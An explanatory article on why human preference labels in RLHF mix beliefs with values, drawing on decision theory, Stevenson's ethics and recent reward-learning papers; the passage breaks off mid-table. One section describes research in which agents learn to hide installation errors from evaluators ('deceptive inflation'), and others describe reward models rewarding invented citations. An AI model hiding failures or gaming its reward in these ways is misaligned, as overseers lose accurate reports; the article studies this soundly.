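# Separating factual uncertainty from value uncertainty in annotators' preference judgments

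## What a preference judgment records and what it leaves out

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. An annotator reads a question and two replies that a model has written, then marks the better one. This mark is called a preference judgment. Developers collect thousands of these judgments and use them to train the model to give the kind of reply that people favour. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

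Annotators can find a judgment close, or disagree about it, for different reasons. Some do not know which reply is true. Some know but cannot decide what matters more. Others have decided but want different things from one another. In each case, the data file usually records only A or B. Whether anyone can recover the reasons, and whether training should treat them differently, are questions for survey research and moral philosophy as much as for machine learning.

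### From a choice to a trained model

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the procedure into three steps. First, developers sample replies from the chat model and collect annotators' judgments on them. Next, they train a reward model, which gives a single score to a reply to a given prompt, so that its scores match the annotators' choices as closely as possible. Finally, the chat model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for straying far from the starting model. Developers often repeat the cycle. Annotators take no part in the last step, so their choices affect it only through the reward model's scores.

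To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of answers A and B, then

$$P(\text{annotator picks A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A one-point lead for A gives a 73% chance that an annotator picks A, and equal scores give 50%.

Only the gap between the scores matters, and it reflects only how often people pick A. A gap of zero could mean that everyone finds the two replies equally good, that people are evenly split between firm preferences for A and for the other reply, or that everyone chooses by coin flip.

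Some detail is lost even before the formula is applied. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes several ways of asking people which reply they prefer. Arena, a public site for comparing models, lets visitors declare a tie. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale that let annotators mark how strongly they preferred one reply, but it had no midpoint, so they had to pick a side. Anthropic then reduced the eight points to a binary signal for the reward model. Lambert adds that the chosen reply only has to be better than the other one shown, so both may be wrong.

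Casper and colleagues write the usual mathematical model of feedback as $y = f(H, x, \epsilon)$, where $H$ is a human whose desires supposedly match some fixed reward function, $x$ is the example the human looks at, $y$ is the feedback they give, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Whatever the human does not know, cannot decide or does not care about has to go into $\epsilon$, because the model has no other term for it. Casper and colleagues offer this model as a simplification and say that it misdescribes real feedback in several ways.

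### How much training still rests on human choices

Laboratories do not publish the balance between human and AI preference data in their latest models, which Lambert calls "unknown". Technical reports from 2026 do show a shift toward reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check or that a grader scores against a written rubric. This is "now a standard stage" of training, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, the primary stage of reinforcement learning uses such rewards across 21 environments, from mathematics and code to safety and chat, and a stage of pure RLHF comes at the end.

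The RLHF scores still depend indirectly on human choices. They come from a generative reward model, a language model that can reason in text before it scores, which is also used throughout the main stage. NVIDIA trained it on two existing collections of human comparisons plus "some more recently collected human preference data". *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company's earlier report, states that such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry reward models. But the generative reward model in that report is itself rewarded in training for matching the preference ranking and the helpfulness scores in its data, so misread labels distort its training too.

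For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist models and merged their skills into one. The chat specialist went through several rounds of RLHF. Its judge can score two replies separately on each of several written principles before forming an overall verdict, but only the overall scores serve as the reward. The reward therefore omits the kind of detail that a bare A or B also seems to lack.

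Anthropic discloses less. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions workers on data platforms who help through "preference selection". Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the training material, alongside users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback and synthetic data from other models. Neither document gives quantities.

Human judgments play a smaller and less direct role than they did in 2023. Misreading them is no safer, though, because an annotator's click may now help train an automated judge that scores far more replies than any person will ever read.

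Many ordinary questions have a right answer in one respect and none in another, which complicates the idea of using checkable rewards for facts and preferences for everything else. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, such as when judging which poem is better or which tone is kinder.

### Five annotators and a question about flu

Suppose a user with flu asks a chat model about antibiotics, and the model produces two answers. Answer A says curtly that antibiotics do not act on flu viruses. Answer B is warm and sympathetic, advises rest, and suggests that a short course of antibiotics may help. A is right on the medical point, though a sensible person might hesitate, partly because doctors do prescribe antibiotics when a bacterial infection such as pneumonia follows flu. Five annotators compare the answers on a form with no tie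 button.

Ines does not know whether antibiotics work on flu. She cares far more about correct advice than about tone, but she cannot tell which answer is correct, so she guesses A. This is factual uncertainty, which means not knowing something about the world that bears on which answer is better.

Tom is a nurse and knows that A is correct, but he can't decide how much its coldness toward a sick and worried person should count against it. He hesitates, then picks A. This is value uncertainty, which means not knowing how much each consideration matters, even when one has all the relevant facts.

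Ruth knows the medicine too, and for her, B's kindness exactly makes up for its error. She is indifferent, meaning she has settled on the judgment that the two answers are equally good. A small improvement to either, such as one more friendly sentence in A, would make her choose it. Without one, she still has to click something, and she clicks B. Tom might click B as well, but the friendly sentence could leave him as torn as before. In that case he is undecided, meaning he has no settled ranking of the answers.

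Karim knows the facts and has no doubts. He picks B because he thinks a frightened patient needs kindness first and that a mistake about medicines matters less. A colleague who knew the same facts might pick A with equal confidence. They would then have a value disagreement, because they weigh the same known features differently. Karim is not missing any information, even if his priorities seem perverse.

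Joe has no view, so to get through the batch he clicks the answer on the left, which happens to be A. A response like his, given only because he had to give one, is a non-attitude. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether RLHF captures genuine preferences, takes the term from opinion research, where people without an opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Annotators have a further motive because, as Casper and colleagues point out, they are often paid per example, which rewards cutting corners.

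The file now holds three votes for A and two for B. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these five votes alone puts A ahead by 0.41 points. A is the correct answer, but of the three annotators who chose it, one was guessing, one could not make up his mind, and one was not reading. The only annotator with a firm preference chose B. If the same five people voted again tomorrow, B might well win.

Ines is not a rare case. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had unlimited time to check a model's summaries and still missed over half of the critical errors.

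### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson (1908–1979) worked out the underlying distinction, between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude, in the 1940s to explain what people are doing when they argue about right and wrong. As Stevenson (1963) defines the terms in *Facts and Values*, two people disagree in belief when they believe things that can't both be true and neither is content to leave the matter there. Doctors who differ over the cause of an illness are an example. People disagree in attitude when one favours a thing that the other opposes or favours less, so that both can't be satisfied, and again neither will let it rest. Stevenson's example is two men who plan to dine together but want different restaurants.

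Most real quarrels involve disagreement in both attitude and belief. A union wants higher wages and the company does not, but they may also disagree about how far the cost of living has risen and what the company can afford. Stevenson argues that the attitudes still control the dispute. They determine which facts are relevant, so the wages of fifty years ago don't matter if learning about them would sway neither side. The dispute ends when the attitudes agree, whatever the parties still believe about the cost of living. Evidence can therefore settle a quarrel about values only to the extent that shared beliefs produce shared attitudes, and Stevenson saw no guarantee that they would. In the flu case, the fact about antibiotics is relevant to Ines because learning it would settle her vote, whereas Karim already knows it and is not swayed by it.

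Someone who sees only an act cannot tell whether beliefs or values produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes Stevenson's example of a chess expert who opens weakly against a novice. The expert may think the move is strong, or he may be being charitable. His move could change because his beliefs about the opening changed or because his desire to win did. Similarly, a vote for B could reflect the annotator's beliefs or values.

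Stevenson also warns that people can disagree in belief even when the topic is attitudes. Two people might disagree about whether most voters will favour a tax, for example, and a count of the votes would settle it. If a developer tells annotators to choose the answer that most users would prefer, Karim and his colleague are making rival predictions about users rather than expressing their own priorities, and one of them is mistaken. Their clicks would be the same if the developer had asked for their own preferences.

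Stevenson wrote mainly about disputes between people. He treated a single person's uncertainty, such as Tom's, as a disagreement with oneself, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later regretted writing so little about it.

*Moral Disagreement and the "Fact/Value Entanglement"* (Faerna, 2008) discusses the philosopher Hilary Putnam's thesis that facts and values are too entangled for any sharp line between them. The flu example gives Putnam some support. "Curt" both describes answer A and criticizes it, so two annotators who differed over whether A is curt might be unable to tell whether they disagreed about facts or values. Still, sorting the votes requires only a difference in what would change them, not a sharp line in every case. A medical reference book would turn Ines's guess into a firm choice but would not change Karim's position.

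### What the cause changes in practice

For Ines, the remedy is to look the fact up. Hiring more people like her is a poor substitute, because if a false belief about antibiotics is common, a larger sample makes the wrong answer win more reliably. Training would then favour warm recommendations of a useless drug. Casper and colleagues describe the general weakness, which is that the reward model learns from approval, and a chat model can exploit the difference between what is good and what people rate highly.

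Looking things up doesn't help Tom or Karim. Tom needs to be asked about his priorities, or given a guideline stating that accuracy about medicines outranks tone. Karim can state his priorities, but someone has to decide whether the model should follow his, his colleague's or each user's own, and more data about flu won't settle that. Ruth's choice should be left open and recorded as a tie, because her forced click for B was random. Joe's label should be discarded rather than kept as a minority preference, because nobody holds that preference.

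Ghafouri and colleagues propose a similar sorting. They would exclude or down-weight non-attitudes, improve the question where annotators form a preference on the spot, and keep genuine preferences as a training signal, using methods that allow for plural values. They identify genuine preferences mainly by their consistency over time and across different wordings of the same question. The scheme, which they do not present as exhaustive, has no separate category for factual error. Suppose Ines had been sure, wrongly, that antibiotics cure flu. She would choose B today and again next month, however the question was worded, and would appear to have a genuine preference for B. But she wants the correct answer, and would change her vote after a minute's reading.

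## How one choice mixes beliefs and values, and when they can be told apart

Decision theorists describe a choice under uncertainty as a sum. They list the ways the world might be that bear on the choice and call each one a state, $s$. The annotator gives each state a probability $p(s)$, and each answer has some worth to her in each state, $u(A,s)$ and $u(B,s)$. She picks A when

$$\sum_s p(s)\,[u(A,s)-u(B,s)] > 0$$

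In this expected-utility rule, $p$ represents the annotator's beliefs and $u$ represents their values, but the label gives only the sign of the sum.

The flu example has two relevant states, one where A is the correct answer and one where B is. Suppose Ines is 60% sure that A is correct. Picking A over B gains her one unit of worth if A is correct and loses her one if it isn't, so her sum is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, and she picks A.

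Another annotator, Leo, is 80% sure that A is correct. He finds A cold, so for him a correct A is only half a unit better than B, and an incorrect A is a full unit worse. His sum is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1, which is 0.2 again.

Ines and Leo differ in what they believe and in what they want, but they vote the same way and would give the same answer if asked how strongly they prefer A. Asking each of them a thousand times wouldn't help either, because both have a margin of 0.2, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that each picks A about 55% of the time. Many other people with different beliefs and values would have the same margin. For example, if a wrong choice loses one unit, someone who is 50% sure that A is right and would gain 1.4 units has a margin of 0.2, and so does someone who is 90% sure and would gain a third of a unit.

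Editing the answers reveals the difference. If someone adds a kind sentence to A, which Leo values at half a unit whatever the medical facts, his margin rises from 0.2 to 0.7. Ines hardly cares about tone, so her margin stays close to 0.2. A reward model that has learned only the 0.2 margin has no basis for predicting either reaction.

### Four groups with the same 60/40 split

The problem gets worse when a developer pools votes. Suppose a hundred annotators compare the flu answers and sixty pick A. At least four quite different groups could produce that result.

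- Shared doubt: all hundred are 70% sure that A is correct, and each stands to gain or lose one unit. Their margin is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so with Bradley-Terry noise each of them picks A about 60% of the time.
- Factual division: sixty are certain that antibiotics do nothing for flu, forty are certain that they work, and everyone cares only about accuracy.
- Value division: everyone knows the medicine. Sixty put accuracy first and forty, like Karim, put kindness first.
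- Near-indifference: everyone knows the medicine and weighs things the same way. A's accuracy beats B's kindness by a little, and passing mood decides many of the clicks.

For any of these groups, a Bradley-Terry model estimates A's lead as ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, the same as for the five annotators who voted three to two. Adding a thousand annotators from the same group would make the estimate more precise but would not show what produced it.

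Two extra observations would separate the groups, at least in these pure cases.

| Cause of the split | The same people vote again | Everyone learns that A is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Shared doubt | Many switch | Votes move towards A |
| Factual division | Few switch | The forty move to A |
| Value division | Few switch | No change |
| Near-indifference | Many switch | No change |

An ordinary preference dataset contains neither observation. Real groups also mix factual and value uncertainty, and one person can be unsure of both the facts and their priorities.

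### Why more choices need not help

For Ines and Leo, a wide enough range of choices could separate beliefs from values, which a single choice cannot do. If another pair of answers doubles what each of them gains when A is correct and leaves the loss unchanged, Ines's margin becomes 0.8 and Leo's becomes 0.6.

Mara is 80% sure that A is correct. She gains 0.75 if she picks A and is right, and loses 2 if she is wrong, because she thinks talking a patient out of a useful drug is much worse than recommending a useless one. Her sum is 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6 − 0.4, which has the same two products as Ines's. If either stake doubles for both women, the products still match. As long as Mara's stakes are 0.75 times Ines's when A is correct and 2 times Ines's when it is wrong, we cannot tell from their choices between answers that Ines is 60% sure and Mara is 80% sure.

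More generally, every choice stays the same if we multiply each state's probability by any positive number $\lambda(s)$, rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one, and divide the state's utilities by $\lambda(s)$. Economists call utilities like Mara's state-dependent because the size of a unit of worth varies with the state. *Subjective Expected Utility with State-Dependent but Action/Observation-Independent Preferences* (Drèze, 2018) explains that in standard models only the products of probabilities and utility scales matter to decisions, so nobody can identify the two separately.

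The idea that bets reveal beliefs owes much to the American statistician Leonard Savage, whose book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave conditions on a person's preferences under which a single probability and a single utility explain all of them. If Mara would rather win ten dollars on "A is correct" than on drawing a red ball from an urn that is 75% red, she must be more than 75% sure of A. This inference holds only if ten dollars is worth the same to her whether or not A is correct. Under one of Savage's conditions, P4, the event a person would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize. *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (Wakker and Zank, 1999) showed that state-dependent expected utility amounts to Savage's system without P4.

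Robert Aumann, a mathematician and economist, described this case to Savage in 1971. A man's wife needs an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. He would rather bet on her survival than on a coin toss, because money would mean little to him if she died. Someone who saw only his bets might conclude that he thinks she will probably survive, when he actually thinks her chances are even.

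Annotators face a mild version of this problem all the time. The harm done by a false answer depends on what the truth is, so the example's values of one unit for being right and minus one for being wrong are a simplification. Beliefs and values can be told apart in some richer settings. Drèze points to work on cases where the person can also influence the outcome or make observations before choosing, but a preference form usually allows neither.

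In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, proposed asking people for their expectations, as a percentage chance, and analysing the answers together with their choices. Economists who wanted to infer preferences from choices usually assumed that they already knew what people expected, often by supposing that the expectations were correct. Manski thought this assumption far too strong. A teenager might skip college because she dislikes studying or because she underestimates what graduates earn, and an economist who assumes she has the earnings right will attribute her choice to a dislike of studying in either case. Many economists distrusted what people say about their own minds. Manski replied that respondents had proved willing and able to answer such questions, while the assumptions economists used instead had little evidence behind them.

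Standard reward modelling makes an assumption similar to the one he attacked. It treats a choice as direct evidence of what the annotator values, as though she knew everything relevant about the two answers. Several research groups have instead tried to include her beliefs in the formula.

### What the annotator expects to happen next

Most of this work concerns robots and games, where people compare short clips of behaviour. A system moves from state to state by taking actions, and each step earns a reward that expresses what the person wants. These rewards add up to the return. The usual choice model scores a clip by its partial return, the total reward earned within the clip, and leaves out the person's beliefs.

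*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid, with a small penalty for each step. Clip A takes one step and ends at the left edge, while clip B takes two, so A has the higher partial return. A sensible person who wants the robot to reach the treasure quickly might still prefer B because it brings the robot closer. Someone with the same goal who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, would prefer A.

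Their alternative adds a term for what the person thinks will follow:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for each step, and $V(s_T)$ is the further reward the person expects from the state where the clip stops. Marklund and Van Roy call the clip's score the bootstrapped return. The usual logistic function then converts the difference between two clips' scores into a choice probability. The person's goals are represented by $r$ and their beliefs by $V$, which may be badly wrong.

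We can separate $r$ from $V$ because $V$ depends only on a clip's last state, while $r$ accumulates over the whole clip. If two clips end in the same state, $V$ cancels and the choice depends only on $r$. Comparisons of clips with different endings then show what the person expects from each ending.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two axioms, a person's goals can be recovered whatever her beliefs. The first axiom is that some reward function captures her preferences among whole futures, including gambles between futures. The second is that she compares clips by comparing the futures she imagines after them, using the same picture of how things continue, right or wrong, for every comparison. In that picture, how often each state occurs in the long run must also not depend on the starting point. Under these axioms, if a pair $(r, V)$ reproduces her preferences between clips, then $r$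 expresses her real goals. This is because her imagined future can shift the rewards only by a constant, and adding the same amount to every step doesn't change how futures rank.

The theorem also requires enough data. Without an assumption about noise, the learner needs repeated comparisons of every pair of clips. With the logistic curve, short clips are enough. Marklund and Van Roy tested this on two simulated people and a five-by-five grid. Both people wanted the robot in the top right corner, but one wrongly believed that it could pass through walls and come out on the far side. The learner recovered the same reward function from both sets of choices. The researchers made the task harder by removing all pairs that ended in the same state, and it then took roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from zero to one. Multiplying $V$ by two, four or eight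 slowed learning markedly, and fixing the end state for all clips sped it up.

The result holds whatever people believe about the environment, provided they choose by bootstrapped return. This includes partial return, which is the case where $V$ is zero. Some researchers think that people instead judge each action by how close it comes to the best available one, a score known as cumulative advantage. If people do that while holding false beliefs about the environment, all three learning methods that Marklund and Van Roy compare can fail, including their own. Inferring what annotators want from their choices therefore requires knowing how they choose.

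### When a means passes for an end

Ignoring $V$ causes problems, which the same group analyzed in a later paper, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025). In its opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may hate them but believe they are better for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook more vegetables, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

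Suppose people choose by bootstrapped return and a developer fits the standard partial-return model. If the data compare single steps from a common starting state, and these comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals $V$ plus a constant, so the reward model has learned only people's expectations. With longer clips, it learns a blend of $r$ and $V$.

Even a weak blend can ruin the result. In the paper's example, the system waits in a common state with zero reward, passes through an instrumental state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal state with a large reward, then returns to the common state to wait again. Suppose the goal's reward is 20 and the chance of leaving the common state is one in a hundred at each step. A full cycle then takes about 102 steps and yields 19, or roughly 0.19 a step. Now suppose the learned reward for the instrumental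 state is mistakenly 1, a twentieth of the goal's reward. Under the learned reward, staying in the instrumental state yields 1 a step, while going round the cycle yields about 0.21. The system therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 a step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of blending leads to this outcome if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

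They admit that the theorem covers only this example and that their definition of blending is probably too strict for real settings. But it is easy to imagine the same mistake in a chat model. Annotators may favour answers with citations because they expect cited claims to be true. A reward model that scores answers higher simply for having citations will also reward invented ones.

### Beliefs about what the system can do

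An annotator may also have views about how competent the system is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road well away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If annotators prefer it because they imagine a perfect driver, but training produces a mediocre one, the car may drive off the cliff.

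In their model a clip's score is

$$\sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)$$

where $\pi_{\text{belief}}$ is the way the annotator imagines that the trained system will behave. The advantage $A$ measures how much better an action is than what that imagined system would do on average, and $\gamma$, a number below one, makes later steps count for less. The scores of two clips again go through a logistic curve.

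The ideal belief, on this account, is whichever one leads to the best trained system that the given set of comparisons can produce. That need not be a belief in perfect behaviour. If an annotator's estimate of the value of one action in one state differs from the ideal by $\delta$, then

$$J_{\text{trained}} \ge J_{\text{best}} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $J$ is the expected return. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 the loss is at most ten times $\delta$, and at 0.99 at most a hundred times. The proof assumes single-step clips, choices without noise, a separate table entry for every state, and training that obeys every preference. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so a wrong belief about one state can change behaviour in others, and the bound doesn't cover that. Nor does it help anyone to measure $\delta$. Dandekar and colleagues describe the ideal belief as a theoretical reference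 point and don't propose estimating it.

In simulation, accurate beliefs usually helped. The researchers gave a grid-walking agent some chance of moving at random and varied how much randomness a simulated annotator assumed. At three of the four noise levels, returns were highest when the annotator's assumption matched the agent's actual randomness. At the other level, where the agent moved at random 10% of the time, an annotator who assumed no randomness produced a return of 3.11, compared with 1.47 for one who assumed the correct 10%.

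Their experiment with people is more directly relevant because it tests whether changing a belief changes a preference. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One watched a simulated self-driving car obey the law and overtake a slower car, another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared fifteen pairs of clips, all showing legal driving, in which one car saved time and the other drove more cautiously. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers cut the groups to 46 people each. For each person, they averaged only the answers given with extremely high confidence.

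People who had seen the crashes leaned more towards cautious driving than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The overall test for a difference between groups gave p = 0.033. The effect size (Cliff's delta) between the two video groups was 0.31. Leaving ties aside, a randomly chosen person from the crash group would be more cautious than one from the good-driving group about 65% of the time. Neither video group differed significantly from the control group.

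Information about the car changed preferences a little, but it is less clear whether it did so only by changing beliefs. A video of a crash may lower a person's opinion of the car, and it may also make safety feel more important, which is a change in values. Dandekar and colleagues asked participants what skills the car still needed and had GPT-4 rate the replies. The crash group sounded more worried about the car, which supports an effect on beliefs but doesn't rule out one on values. The confidence filter is also a poor fit for a study of uncertainty, because it removed doubtful answers along with careless ones. The researchers used it because low confidence on online platforms often means that someone is rushing.

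In this study, the uncertain fact was the car's ability, and all participants could see what the car did in each clip. Ines, by contrast, can see the whole answer but can't tell whether it is true.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Her position is closer to the one that Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse. Their evaluator receives an observation $o$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B(\vec{s} \mid o)$ about the true sequence of events $\vec{s}$ behind it. If $G(\vec{s})$ is what that sequence is really worth to her, she chooses by

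$$P(\text{picks } o) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\sum_{\vec{s}} B(\vec{s}\mid o)\,G(\vec{s}) - \sum_{\vec{s}} B(\vec{s}\mid o')\,G(\vec{s})\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how noisy her choices are. Apart from the noise, this is the expected-utility rule again, with $B$ for the probabilities and $G$ for the worth.

Lang and colleagues first consider a developer who ignores $B$ and trains as usual. Their example is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. If a log doesn't mention a package, the agent may never have tried to install it, or the installation may have failed and the agent hid the error. An evaluator who thinks hiding is unlikely rates a clean log above one with an error in it, so training teaches the agent to hide its failures. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. An overly suspicious evaluator marks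 down silence even when all went well, so the agent proves that it did the work by producing long logs that she doesn't want, which they call overjustification. They also prove a result for the case where each true sequence produces one fixed observation. If a policy is best by the standard method but not truly best, it must show at least one of these faults relative to a truly best policy that the standard method would not choose.

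They then suppose that the developer knows $B$ exactly. This is enough to recover the evaluator's values if her beliefs vary enough from case to case. Suppose that, whatever she sees, she thinks there is a 60% chance of history X and a 40% chance of history Y. If the worth of X rises by 2 and the worth of Y falls by 3, the expected worth of every observation changes by 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. All her choices stay the same, so no amount of data on them can reveal the change. But if another observation makes her 80% sure of X, the same change raises the expected worth of that observation by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1, and her choices reveal it.

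The general theorem says the same thing in linear algebra. Write $\mathbf{B}$ for the table of beliefs, with a row for each observation and a column for each history. Unlimited choices determine $G$ up to a constant and up to whatever lies in

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$$

The first part, $\ker \mathbf{B}$, contains every change in worth that averages to zero under each of the evaluator's beliefs. The second, $\operatorname{im}\mathbf{\Gamma}$, contains the changes that can come from adding up rewards state by state. If the two share only zero, the choices identify her values. In the hidden-errors example, they also share nonzero changes. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed messages, so her choices can't determine a separate value for each case.

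A developer will never know $\mathbf{B}$ exactly, but Lang and colleagues prove that when the ambiguity is zero, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only proportionally small errors in the inferred values. The constant of proportionality can still be large if the evaluator's beliefs barely vary. In four simulated cases, the standard method never found the best behaviour, while a method given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. The researchers attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain in that case.

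Trying to learn $B$ from the same choices raises the same problem as with Ines and Mara. Lang and colleagues cite a related 2018 result by Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong that nobody can learn both how a person chooses and what she values without further assumptions.

### A belief model that is good enough

$\mathbf{B}$ is psychologically unrealistic as well as unknown, because nobody has a probability for every possible sequence of events in a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace it with beliefs about features, which are properties the evaluator cares about, such as whether a piece of code is simple or has a security hole. Each feature has a worth, and the evaluator's rating is the sum of those worths, each weighted by how strongly she believes the feature is present.

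One of their examples shows how to work out a person's values from her ratings when we know what features she believes each item has. A child rates one story at 1 and another at 4. The first has one part non-linear storytelling and one part moral lesson, and the second has three parts non-linear storytelling and two parts moral lesson. If $x$ is the value she places on each part of non-linear storytelling and $y$ the value she places on each part of moral lesson, then $x + y = 1$ and $3x + 2y = 4$, so $x = 2$ and $y = -1$. She likes non-linear storytelling and dislikes moral lessons. With four suitable stories, they can recover her feelings about four features.

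A developer can sometimes infer an evaluator's values even when some of her beliefs are mistaken. Suppose she rates several blocks of code and notices no vulnerabilities, although one block contains one. Her ratings then contain no information about how much she minds vulnerabilities, and an inferred reward that favours them would fit her feedback perfectly. If she also rates a block in which she does notice a vulnerability, the developer can work out her true values, provided the developer knows which vulnerability she missed. More generally, for this to work, the evaluator must sometimes believe she sees each bad thing the system might do.

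Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when it leaves no ambiguity about what the evaluator values. They then relax the requirement that the developer know the true model, asking only for a model that covers it. A model covers the true one if, for every set of values the true model allows, it has a set that assigns the same worth to all behaviour and implies the same feedback on all observations. If the covering model is also complete, any values in it that fit the feedback give the right answer about what the evaluator values.

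A developer can make covering easier by adding features, but a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. Prior knowledge can reduce this ambiguity. In one example, a robot hand presses a button on a small grid, and the evaluator watches from below and can't see how high the hand is. The developer knows in advance that she doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored. A model that uses this fact leaves no ambiguity, while one that allows different rewards for mirror-image scenes leaves some.

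For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest taking a large AI model's internal representations as the features. There is evidence that many human concepts correspond to simple directions in them. A second version of the model would have to stand in for the evaluator and overlook what she overlooks. They propose prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it, or using an earlier, less capable version from the same training run. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and didn't test it. Prompting a model to answer like a layperson may change what it writes without removing knowledge from its internal representations. The main theory also assumes that evaluators can give a numerical rating. If an evaluator makes choices instead, developers learn her scores only up to an unknown constant, which can distort the inferred values in a typical AI model.

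### What happens when the annotator reads text

All four ways of modelling beliefs run into difficulty with an ordinary chat comparison like the one about flu.

Marklund and Van Roy assume that a person can tell to some extent from a clip whether her goals are being met. Someone watching a robot can see it reach the corner. But Ines wants correct advice and can't see whether she is getting it, so she is uncertain about the reward for what is already on the screen, and $V$ cannot represent that uncertainty. Their method for separating $r$ from $V$ also relies on different paths leading to the same state. If the state of a conversation is the text so far, as researchers usually define it, two different replies never lead to the same state. Comparisons of finished replies then give one total for each reply, which a developer can divide between $r$ and $V$ in any way.

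Dandekar and colleagues' model covers beliefs about how well the system will perform. Those beliefs could matter for a chat model that carries out long tasks, but their model does not cover other factual beliefs, such as whether antibiotics work on flu.

The approach of Lang and colleagues fits better, because the truth of a claim can be part of the hidden history behind what the annotator sees. But $\mathbf{B}$ would then need Ines's probability for every claim in every answer she reads, and different probabilities for Joe and Ruth. Preference files don't contain these probabilities. Lang and Forré's features would make $\mathbf{B}$ smaller but wouldn't supply its entries. "Accurate" can be a single feature with a single worth, but the developer still needs to know how accurate each annotator thought each answer was.

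One idea from the robot work does carry over. Comparing clips that end in the same state cancels out the annotator's expectations, and comparing answers that make the same factual claims can cancel out her beliefs in much the same way. If Ines compares two answers that both say antibiotics don't act on flu, one curt and one kind, the probability she gives that claim applies equally to both, so her choice depends only on how much she values kindness. This works if kindness adds the same amount to a true answer as to a false one. If she finds a false answer worse when it is kind than when it is curt, her choice also depends on how likely she thinks the claim is to be true.

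Pairs like these can show how much Ines likes kindness, but not how much accuracy she would give up for it. Measuring that requires her to compare a kind answer with a more accurate one, and her choice then depends on her 60% estimate again.

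## What annotators disagree about in existing preference data

Researchers can seldom ask annotators why they disagreed, because the job ended long ago, but they can go back to the pairs of answers that split opinion and work out what might have caused the disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Diverging Preferences* for two large collections of human judgments on chat answers. They believe they were the first to study disagreement over preferences of this general kind.

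### Ten causes of a split vote

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four annotators, who pick the better answer or declare a tie and mark the winner as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators score each answer separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues turned these scores into preferences, treating a one-point gap as slight and anything larger as significant. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so the team used the individual annotations for all 12,000 pairs.

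A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. About 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 fit this definition. Annotators significantly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The definition excludes pairs where everybody leaned only slightly, where one would expect to find several people who are torn, like Tom, or indifferent, like Ruth. The results therefore mostly concern people with firmer preferences.

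The researchers drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they assigned the same causes. When only identical sets of causes counted as agreement, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Agreement was 0.68 and 0.62 on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping sets.

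| Cause | What the annotators split over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Two valid readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
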